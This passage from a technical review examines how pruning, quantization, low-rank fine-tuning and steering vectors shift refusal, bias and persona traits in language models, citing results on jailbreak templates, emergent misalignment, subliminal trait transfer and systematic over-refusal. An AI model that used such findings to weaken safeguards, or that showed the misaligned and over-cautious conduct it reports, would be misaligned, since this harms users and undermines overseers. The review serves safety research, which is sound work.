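Pruning half the weights therefore causes an error about three times as large as 4-bit rounding does. That difference could explain much of the extra damage, even if shrinkage plays no role.

### The refusal direction after pruning

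Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B after pruning half the weights and after quantization. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. In the quantized models, this direction was almost identical to the original, with cosine similarities of at least 0.99, but in the pruned models it was often quite different.

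They ran Wanda with two kinds of sample text, either harmful requests with refusals or ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that didn't get a recognizable refusal, first on their own and then with added text designed to defeat refusal.

| Model | Similarity to original direction | Plain requests | With attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | | 16% | 9% |
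| Llama-2, Wanda, refusal samples | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary samples | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3, original | | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, refusal samples | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary samples | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

The plain requests lacked the usual chat format, which probably explains why the original Llama-2 did worse on them than on the attacks.

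Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to the change in direction, but the table doesn't support this well. Two pruned Llama-2 models have nearly the same similarity, yet one failed to refuse 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. Of the two pruned Llama-3 models, the one with the more similar direction was less safe.

The low similarities may also come partly from the measurement, because the procedure often picked the direction from a different layer or token position after pruning. In the one pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90. The quantized models had much smaller errors, since the stated compression rate of 50% corresponds to 8 bits per weight.

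The sample text is a more promising explanation. In both models, refusal was more vulnerable to attack text when Wanda used ordinary instructions as its samples. This is what one would expect if Wanda removed weights that mattered mainly on harmful requests. But with 100 requests, each difference is close to what chance could produce.

Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair that strengthens one layer's output along the original refusal direction. This cut the 60% figure to about 48% and hardly affected results on ordinary tests. The repair partly counteracts shrinkage, but it might also make an unpruned model refuse more, so its success doesn't show that shrinkage caused the loss.

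### Removing whole layers

Each layer adds its result to its input, so deleting a layer sets its contribution to zero. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell in all four models, from a range of 66–97% to a range of 29–51%.

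Undirected noise can't easily explain a fall in the refusal rate to 29%. If most margins favor refusal and their distribution is symmetric, even very strong noise only lowers the rate toward 50%. Either the pruning pushed the models toward compliance or it damaged them too much to produce a recognizable refusal. The second is plausible because their scores for math and calling software tools fell almost to zero, and refusals were counted by searching for phrases.

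Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models briefly, which had a large effect on refusal. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. When the retraining included safety examples, it again refused more than half of the harmless requests.

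Pruned models can also become too cautious. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026) pruned models that operate household devices, retrained them, and then tested them. They found that heavy pruning could lead to systematic over-refusal even after the retraining, which may itself have contributed to the caution.

### Social bias

In the largest test of bias, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three chat models and asked them the same 12,148 ambiguous questions about social groups that they used in testing quantization. After Wanda removed half its weights, Mistral-7B gave stereotyped answers 51.9% of the time, up from 28.2%, while its perplexity rose by only 3.5%. The other two models hardly changed at that level of pruning.

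At 70%, stereotyped answers increased in all three models. Subtraction again gives the counter-stereotyped share.

| Model | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% → 33.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% | 92.9% → 33.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% → 40.5% | 11.3% → 33.0% | 60.5% → 26.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% → 38.1% | 5.3% → 34.9% | 79.8% → 27.0% |

Gemma's answers are split almost exactly into thirds, as random guessing would produce. In the other two models, counter-stereotyped answers increased more than stereotyped ones. As with 3-bit rounding, the models mainly became less likely to answer "unknown" and didn't develop a stronger preference for stereotypes. Mistral's 51.9% at the lower level is harder to interpret. It is well above the third expected from guessing among three answers, but close to the 50% expected from a model that never answered "unknown" and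 guessed between the two people.

In other tests, pruning changed results in both directions. Proskurina and colleagues measured how often models correctly said that a question couldn't be answered. After Wanda removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, this rate rose from 30.1% to 42.0% on one set of questions but fell from 76.4% to 68.2% on BBQ. Their own method adds pairs of sentences about different groups to SparseGPT's sample text and penalizes errors in the difference between the two sentences in each pair. With this method, the rate was 60.5% on the first set and 70.7% on BBQ, which is still below the unpruned model's rate on BBQ.

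Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) removed 15% of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Stereotyped choices rose by about 7 points on questions about men and fell by about 9 points on questions about women, so the overall rate barely changed.

### The missing control

No published test of refusal or social bias appears to compare ordinary pruning with random error of the same size. Rath and Maliakkal included random pruning, but they matched only the number of removed weights, not the size of the error. By the estimate above, removing a random half of the weights makes an error more than twice as large as removing the smallest half. Random pruning also raised Mistral's perplexity from 4.37 to 97,849, which is too much damage for a useful control. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network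 Pruning* (2019) compared pruning with Gaussian noise, but the noise was as large as a typical weight, and the paper tested how well networks generalize.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) comes closest to a proper control. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. The experiment compares removing 1,000 chosen weights with removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices. Removing a weight creates an error as large as the weight, so the errors are also similar in size. But the experiment tests the targeted removal of very few weights, not compression.

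The same control wouldn't work for magnitude pruning, which has already removed all the weights of that size. An experimenter could instead take the weights that pruning would remove, set a random half of them to zero, and double the rest. Each weight's error would be the same size as in the pruned model, but the shrinkage would average out. If refusals still fell by as much over several random draws, shrinkage would not be the cause.

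## Low-rank fine-tuning

Unlike rounding and pruning, which change weights without reference to any particular behavior, fine-tuning moves them at each step in the direction that makes the training text more likely. The changes to individual weights may be tiny, but they are coordinated. This is clearest in low-rank fine-tuning, where all the changes to a matrix have to follow a few shared patterns.

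### The same change in two patterns

Suppose every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes by 0.001, some up and some down. The squares of these 16.8 million changes sum to about 16.8. The square root of that sum, about 4.1, is the **Frobenius norm** of the change, and it is the same whatever the signs. The **spectral norm**, which is the length of the longest output the change can produce from an input vector of length 1, depends on the signs.

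If every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix changes by 0.001 with a random sign, the spectral norm of the change is about 2 × 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.13. Suppose instead that each row and each column has a sign, and the sign of each entry's change is the product of the two. Every row of the change is then the same list of numbers or its negative, so the change has rank one. If an input of length 1 has entries that are all 1/64 in size and match the column signs, the 4,096 terms in each row add up instead of cancelling, and each output is 4,096 × 0.001/64 = 0.064 in size. The 4,096 outputs form a vector of length 64 × 0.064, or about 4.1.

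| Signs | Change per entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Effect on a typical random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 4.1 | 0.13 | 0.064 |
| Rank one | 0.001 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.064 |

The rank-one change can stretch an input 32 times as far as the random change can, but its effect on a typical random input is no larger. Its effect is concentrated on inputs that resemble the column pattern. An input with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to that pattern produces an output of 0.41, three times the most that random signs can produce. The output always lies along the same line, so the effects on different prompts can add up.

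In the notation of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, LoRA adds (*α*/*r*)*BA* to a weight matrix, where *r* is the rank and *α* sets the strength. With a rank of one, *B* is a single column **b** and *A* a single row **a**, and the added output for an input **x** is

*α* (**a** · **x**) **b**

The input affects only the size and sign of what the adapter adds along **b**. If **a** · **x** is about the same on most prompts, so is the vector the adapter adds. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is then equivalent to adding a steering vector.

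Fine-tuning without a rank limit also produces coordinated changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all 14 billion weights of a model to refuse harmful requests and measured the stable rank of the changes, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It was about 40 to 100 in most layers. In the example above, the stable rank is 1 for the rank-one pattern and about 1,000 for random signs. A change with the same Frobenius norm as those two and a stable rank of 40 to 100 would have a spectral norm of 0.4 to 0.65, three to five times that of the random change.

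### How harmless examples add up

For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Training adds up many of these products. If the inputs and output gradients of different examples have something in common, so do the products.

In harmless training examples, the reply does what the user asked, whatever the subject. This shared feature probably matters for refusal, because each example may slightly favor answering over refusing.

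Suppose training takes 1,000 steps of equal length, each with a cosine similarity of 0.05 to some fixed direction and otherwise unrelated to the other steps. Along that direction, the steps add up to 50 step lengths, while the unrelated parts add up to only about √1,000, or 32. The total change then has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 to the fixed direction.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of such a shared component. They compared how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The overlap between the two sets of shifts was moderate to high.

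### Splitting the change into parts

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, divide the effect of fine-tuning into three parts:

fine-tuned weights = original weights + task part − lost safety + remainder

The change from fine-tuning has three parts: a task part, which improves the model at its new job; the lost safety, which is movement against the safety direction; and a remainder. The method estimates the safety direction by training the original model on 500 harmful exchanges and reversing the resulting change. It keeps only the part of the reversed change that lies in directions active when the original model refuses 128 harmful requests, and adds that part to the fine-tuned model.

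One test used LoRA to train two models to sort news stories by topic. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 9% of the openly harmful requests in the AdvBench collection, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 4%. After the repair, both models refused all of them, and their accuracy at sorting news changed by at most one point.

The repair is weaker evidence for the decomposition than it looks, because adding a vector that promotes refusal would probably raise refusals in any model, whether or not fine-tuning had removed that vector. The losses in refusal may also be overstated. A model trained to reply with topic labels might answer a harmful request with a label, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm.

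Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that the safety part can't be separated cleanly. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training and found its strongest directions. They fine-tuned models on math problems or on harmful replies and kept only the part of each weight change that lay along those directions. This made the math training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping random directions that retained the same amount of change.

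They also removed the safety directions from models trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, but math ability fell faster. They found the same general pattern in five Llama and Qwen models.

The two groups disagree about whether the safety part of the change affects only safety. They don't dispute the equation, since one can split any change along any chosen direction. But they chose their directions differently and tested different skills, and sorting news may depend less on the shared directions than solving math problems does.

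### Refusal after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models with one pass through ordinary instruction data, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
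|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs changed all the weights, but later work found similar safety losses with LoRA. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on school math problems, though training on harmful data caused larger ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that attack success rose in Llama-2 and Mistral after training on math, code or movie-review sentiment. In models that take spoken input, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on carefully selected harmless recordings raised attack success from single digits to as much as 87%. Those models could still detect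 harm but had stopped refusing.

Qi and colleagues also noticed that the same categories, including malware and fraud, tended to weaken most in both models and on every dataset. This suggests a common direction but doesn't prove one, because undirected noise would also weaken those categories most if they had the smallest margins.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) provide better evidence of a directional shift. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests, as well as on harmless requests worded to sound alarming.

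| Averages over six orders | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful requests | 52.1% | 68.7% | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| Refusals of alarming but harmless requests | 13.0% | 4.0% | 72.4% | 12.3% |

Undirected noise tends to move rates toward the middle, so it could explain part of Llama's rise in harmful replies. It doesn't explain Mistral's changes well. Mistral's rate of harmful replies started near one half and rose in all six orders, while its rate of refusing harmless requests started low and fell by more than two thirds. Both models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, as we would expect from a shared offset. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test random weight changes of the same size, so the inference that the changes were directional rests on the pattern of the shifts.

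### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested random changes that were not matched to fine-tuning. They moved the weights of four chat models in random directions, scaled so that a distance of 1 was as large as the weights themselves. At each point, they gave the model 80 openly harmful requests and searched its replies for refusal phrases.

Near the original weights, refusals stayed at about the original level. Further away, they collapsed abruptly, while performance on ordinary tasks declined gradually and the models still wrote fluently. Peng and colleagues call the stable region a "safety basin". In their account, fine-tuning weakens refusal by moving a model out of this region, and a model that stays inside remains safe.

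The flat bottom of the basin may be partly due to the test, since models probably refuse openly harmful requests by wide margins. In the HarmBench experiment by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, refusals instead declined steadily as noise increased.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite for jailbreak prompts, many of which failed after small random changes to the weights. An attacker often adjusts such a prompt only until it barely works on one exact set of weights, so the model probably complies by a small margin.

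*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that one large training step can push a model out of the basin, while many small steps might keep it inside. But if the small steps share a direction, they will eventually move the model to the edge too.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior with no obvious connection to the training data. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. About 20% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, including misogyny and talk of destroying humanity. This is called **emergent misalignment**.

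In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that very small adapters could cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and training methods, down to a single rank-one adapter. Such an adapter can only add or subtract some amount of one vector at one place in the model, so a shift along that vector is enough to trigger the misalignment.

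Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice using one rank-one adapter, then asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. Misaligned answers rose sharply, but the researchers saw no strong effect on a standard set of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal can therefore occur separately.

Rao and colleagues doubt some of the claims about how the effect behaves. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths matched, training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

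Separate training runs also seem to arrive at similar directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models and changed the models' behavior by intervening along them. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took such a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its initial training. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same size. The effect is small, but the control shows that direction matters as well as size.

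They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code. Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With a rank-one adapter, the change in activations had a cosine similarity of +0.17 to the misalignment direction, compared with −0.10 for full fine-tuning. They argue that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the flawed code as a narrow skill, so a broad change of character is the easiest way to fit the examples.

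Low rank isn't always necessary, though. When the training data was openly bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. All these results come from one model family, and some rest on a single training run.

### Predicting changes in character

**Persona vectors** extend this approach to other traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations when prompted to display a trait, such as malice, with its activations when prompted to suppress it. The difference is the persona vector. *Where is the Mind?* describes how movement along these vectors predicted the way narrow fine-tuning would change a model's character.

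These directions can exist before fine-tuning begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them at many points during the initial training of an OLMo model. They formed early, and adding them to the finished chat model still changed its traits. A small update can therefore have a large effect by strengthening a direction that the rest of the model already responds to.

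Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent a trait from developing. They added the trait's vector to the activations during training, which reduced the pressure on the weights to produce the trait. Drake and Eberstadt did the reverse, steering a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions caused no increase. They conclude that removing a direction can backfire when it is only one part of how the model fits the data. The weights may also have moved further toward misalignment to compensate for the steering, and then overshot once it stopped.

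### Subliminal learning

Training data can push a model toward a trait that doesn't appear in the data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it **subliminal learning**. They used a teacher model that had a preference, such as a love of owls, to generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists picked up the preference when it and the teacher started from the same model.

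Their theorem explains why for a single small step. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount **d**. Let *J* be the matrix of sensitivities that gives the change in the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs for a small change in the weights. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J***d**. If the student takes one step of size *ε* to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

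**s** = *ε J*ᵀ*J* **d**

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

**s** · **d** = *ε* |*J***d**|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, never against it. If the teacher's own movement was a small step that lowered some loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, to first order.

The theorem covers only one training step from a shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a whole training run. Their teacher model learned to recognize handwritten digits using ten of its thirteen outputs. The student learned only to match the other three outputs on images of random noise. Although it was never trained on images of digits, it then recognized 55.3% of them correctly, compared with 10%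 for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best match the teacher's extra outputs with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. Two random directions in a network of this size, about 270,000 weights, typically have a similarity of about 0.002 in magnitude. When the researchers removed the overlapping component wherever it was positive, the student matched the extra outputs just as well but recognized only 10.1% of digits, so an overlap too small to notice in any one step was responsible for the entire effect.

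Another method penalized the student for moving away from its original outputs early in training. It reduced the overlap for a while, but accuracy still reached 49.0%.

Later work has relaxed the requirement that teacher and student start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on number lists from teachers that favored a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favored the animal more than any control did, and its probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. Some of the signal is in how often each number appears, since random lists with the same frequencies kept 40 to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models. Transfer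 also occurred when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

### Successive fine-tunes and merged adapters

If harmless tasks share a direction, fine-tuning on one after another should push a model further each time. Averaging the results of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado over their six orders gives these attack success rates:

| Model | Original | After one task | After two | After three |
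|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

The shift accumulates, but the first task causes most of it. Llama's final rate also depended on the order of the tasks, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%, and both models ended least safe when science questions came last.

Tasks don't seem to each add a fixed amount to attack success. Training on code first raised it from 52.1% to 59.2% in Mistral and from 5.8% to 30.4% in Llama. When code came last, attack success fell in all four cases, once from 72.9% to 57.9%. Training on code seems to pull a model toward a particular level of compliance, whether the model starts above or below it. Most of these figures come from a single run of each order, so the smaller differences could be chance.

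People also combine separately trained adapters by adding or averaging their changes. If four adapters share a component and are otherwise unrelated, adding them multiplies the shared part by four but only doubles the size of the rest. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and halves the rest. Either way, a shift toward compliance that the adapters share should be larger relative to their other changes after merging.

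The evidence on merging adapters mostly concerns ability. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that a simple merge of four adapters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school math problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on a coding test from 62.8% to 44.5%. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging a refusal adapter with others can dilute its effect, but does not measure the loss. Little research has tested whether merging several harmless adapters weakens refusal more than each does alone.

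### Protecting refusal during training

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report that more than thirty methods now exist for preventing or repairing such losses. They note that researchers typically test each method on their own fine-tuned model with their own judge, so the published scores are hard to compare.

One approach restricts how the weights can move. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, collect the inputs that reach certain matrices when the original model refuses harmful requests. If *X* contains those inputs, they allow only changes Δ*W* for which

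Δ*W X* ≈ 0

Such changes barely affect the matrix's output on those requests but leave it free to change on others.

They argue that this isn't enough, because a layer's output also depends on its incoming activations **h**. To first order, and leaving out the layer's nonlinearity, the output changes by

*W* Δ**h** + Δ*W* **h**

The constraint controls only the second term. Because it applies to only one type of matrix, changes to the others can still alter the activations. The researchers therefore also penalize changes in internal features associated with refusal. They report that, in tests on four models, the combination gave the lowest harmfulness scores of the methods they compared, with little loss of accuracy on the new task.

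Another approach keeps the probabilities of a few output tokens close to those of the original model during fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found 50 tokens, including "I" and "cannot", that a safety-trained model favored most compared with its base version. Raising the scores of these tokens in Qwen2.5-7B cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens resulted in 35.0%. When their method constrained such tokens during fine-tuning on data that was up to 10% harmful, attack success was 6 to 9% on one test and 14 to 30% on another, and accuracy on the new tasks was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

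A low rate of harmful replies can have a high cost. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety-related examples into each task in three ways. The model either learned the supplied replies, which were refusals for harmful requests and answers for harmless ones, or learned to match its original scores on those replies, or did both. These are the results for Mistral, averaged over three task orders:

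| Training | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless requests | Similarity to original refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 1 |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 0.74 |
| With supplied replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 0.72 |
| With original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 0.98 |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 0.96 |

Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so they did not reveal that the model trained on supplied replies now refused two thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original scores kept the model closest to its earlier behavior, including its compliance with nearly half of the harmful requests.

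How far the refusal direction turned did not predict safety either. It turned about as far in the model that became least safe as in the one that almost never gave a harmful reply. In Llama, after training on supplied replies, erasing the model's own refusal direction removed only 6% of its refusals, compared with 69% in the original model. A method that only preserves this direction may therefore miss changes in refusal elsewhere in the model.

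## Edits to a model's activations

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, much as a rank-one adapter does, but without training or any change to the weights. A vector chosen to bring out one trait may also point partly toward or away from refusal.

### One vector at every token

Li and colleagues examine vectors that, much like persona vectors, are the average difference in activation between answers that display a trait and answers that display its opposite. Adding such a vector **v** replaces each activation **h** with **h** + *m***v**, where *m* sets the strength and a negative *m* suppresses the trait.

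If *m***v** has a length of 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction, adding it moves every token's activation by −2 along that direction. Attention takes weighted averages over tokens, which don't reduce a movement that all the tokens share. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that the added vector also persists to the end of the model, because each layer adds its result to its input.

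Random vectors behave differently. In a model with 4,096 activation values per token, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 to any fixed direction. If later layers pass each addition on unchanged, the movements along the refusal direction are:

| Added vector, length 10 | One token | Average over 100 tokens | Same average, edits at five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | −2 | −2 | −10 |
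| One random vector, used throughout | ±0.16 | ±0.16 | ±0.8 |
| New random vector for each token and layer | ±0.16 | ±0.016 | ±0.035 |

In practice, attention weights some tokens more than others and later layers respond to the edit, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

### Traits unrelated to refusal

Li and colleagues tested nine vectors for traits that aren't explicitly about refusal, such as sycophancy, openness, opposition to LGBTQ rights and a model's awareness of being a text model. They steered six chat models at one layer each: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first on their own and then inside two simple templates meant to get around refusal. One template dictates how the reply should open, and the other restricts its wording.

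The largest changes in attack success were +57 and −50 points, but most were much smaller. The table shows the average absolute change over all traits and strengths. The figure in brackets is the share of the variation between vectors explained by their overlap with the refusal direction.

| Model | Plain requests | Opening template | Wording template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 (66%) | 1.4 (2%) | 3.3 (88%) |
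| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 (90%) | 2.8 (87%) | 4.9 (94%) |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 (85%) | 5.6 (87%) | 4.3 (64%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 (92%) | 13.5 (85%) | 8.2 (88%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 (61%) | 20.6 (91%) | 15.6 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 (84%) | 12.7 (88%) | 17.9 (91%) |

To get the bracketed figures, Li and colleagues measured how quickly attack success changed with each vector's strength, then fitted a line relating this slope to the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. With the opening template, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in slope in five models. It explained almost none in Qwen2.5-3B, but steering barely affected that model with this template, so there was little variance to explain. With the wording template, cosine similarity explained 88% of the variance in Qwen2.5-3B.

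A trait's meaning predicted less reliably how steering toward it would affect attack success. Steering toward sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect, but steering toward cooperation with other AIs lowered it.

Several results suggest that the vectors shift behavior in a consistent direction rather than adding noise. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on attack success. The self-awareness vector, which opposes the refusal direction, also made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, while the vector against LGBTQ rights made them refuse many more. Li and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, a control that the strict definition of a directional shift requires. But noise would not explain why the sign of a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the sign of the shift.

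They also found that attack success changed more steeply with overlap in larger Qwen models, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. Another explanation is that the vectors were longer in those models. At a given cosine similarity, a vector's push along the refusal direction is proportional to its length.

### Why ability tests can miss the change

Li and colleagues report that steering left general ability almost unchanged, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the steering may not have been active during a trivia test. Each of the four Qwen models got exactly the same score on that test under every vector and sign shown, although their scores on another knowledge test moved by up to 12 points.

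There is a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern, though. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed steering in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For a small strength *α*,

likelihood loss ≈ *Kα*²

where *K* depends on the vector and the data. As with rounding, the first-order term is zero at the minimum of the loss, but the probability of the steered concept starts to rise roughly in proportion to *α*. At a tenth of a given small strength, the likelihood loss is a hundredth as large, but the concept still gets about a tenth of its boost.

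They measured likelihood loss in real language models on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero. The probability of the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. They didn't measure refusal, but a push along the refusal direction should follow the same arithmetic. Kaya's half-size rounding error is consistent with this, since it shifted Llama's refusals with almost no likelihood loss.

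### Removing the overlap with refusal

If the overlap causes the change in attack success, removing it from the vector should prevent the change. Let **r** be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Li and colleagues replaced each steering vector with

**v** − (**v** · **r**) **r**

which is at right angles to **r**. The average change in attack success shrank by 15 to 25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the effect remained.

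Overlap can predict an effect without causing all of it, so this result is compatible with the strong correlations. Suppose a vector's push along the measured refusal direction always comes with a push four times as large along other directions that also control refusal. The overlap would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing it would eliminate only a fifth of that effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may recreate the removed part. Churn probably also accounts for some of the remaining effect, especially on plain requests, where the average change was only a few points.

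In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026) reported a more effective repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* Instead of removing the known refusal direction, they used optimization to search for a direction whose removal met three aims:

- On harmful requests, words typical of refusal should be at least as likely as they were without steering.
- On prompts about the trait, the model's output should stay close to that of the original steered model.
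- On harmless requests, words typical of refusal should not become more likely.

They tested vectors for three traits on plain requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they hadn't used in the search. These are the average attack success rates:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
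| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the rise in Qwen2.5-14B but only about 15% in the other two models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The vectors' average effect on the intended traits ranged from 88% of the original in Qwen2.5-14B to 113% in Llama. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests were at most about 4 points higher than with the original vectors.

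The learned directions for different traits also overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that they had not used in the search. This cut the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points, so part of the problem is common to several traits.

### Did the repair remove a push or add one?

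Li and Kasneci conclude that steering vectors contain a separable component that harms safety. But removing a component can also add a push toward refusal. Suppose a vector is (1, 0), where the second number is its push toward refusal. Removing its component along (1, −1) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which promotes refusal even though the original vector had no effect on it.

Reversing the sign of the vector helps test this possibility. The table shows how much attack success with the wording template changed compared with no steering, averaged over the three traits.

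| Model | Original, *m* = +1.5 | Original, *m* = −1.5 | Repaired, *m* = +1.5 | Repaired, *m* = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +27.3 | −17.0 | −12.5 | −25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +33.0 | −8.9 | −2.9 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +36.7 | +13.2 | +1.9 | −3.0 |

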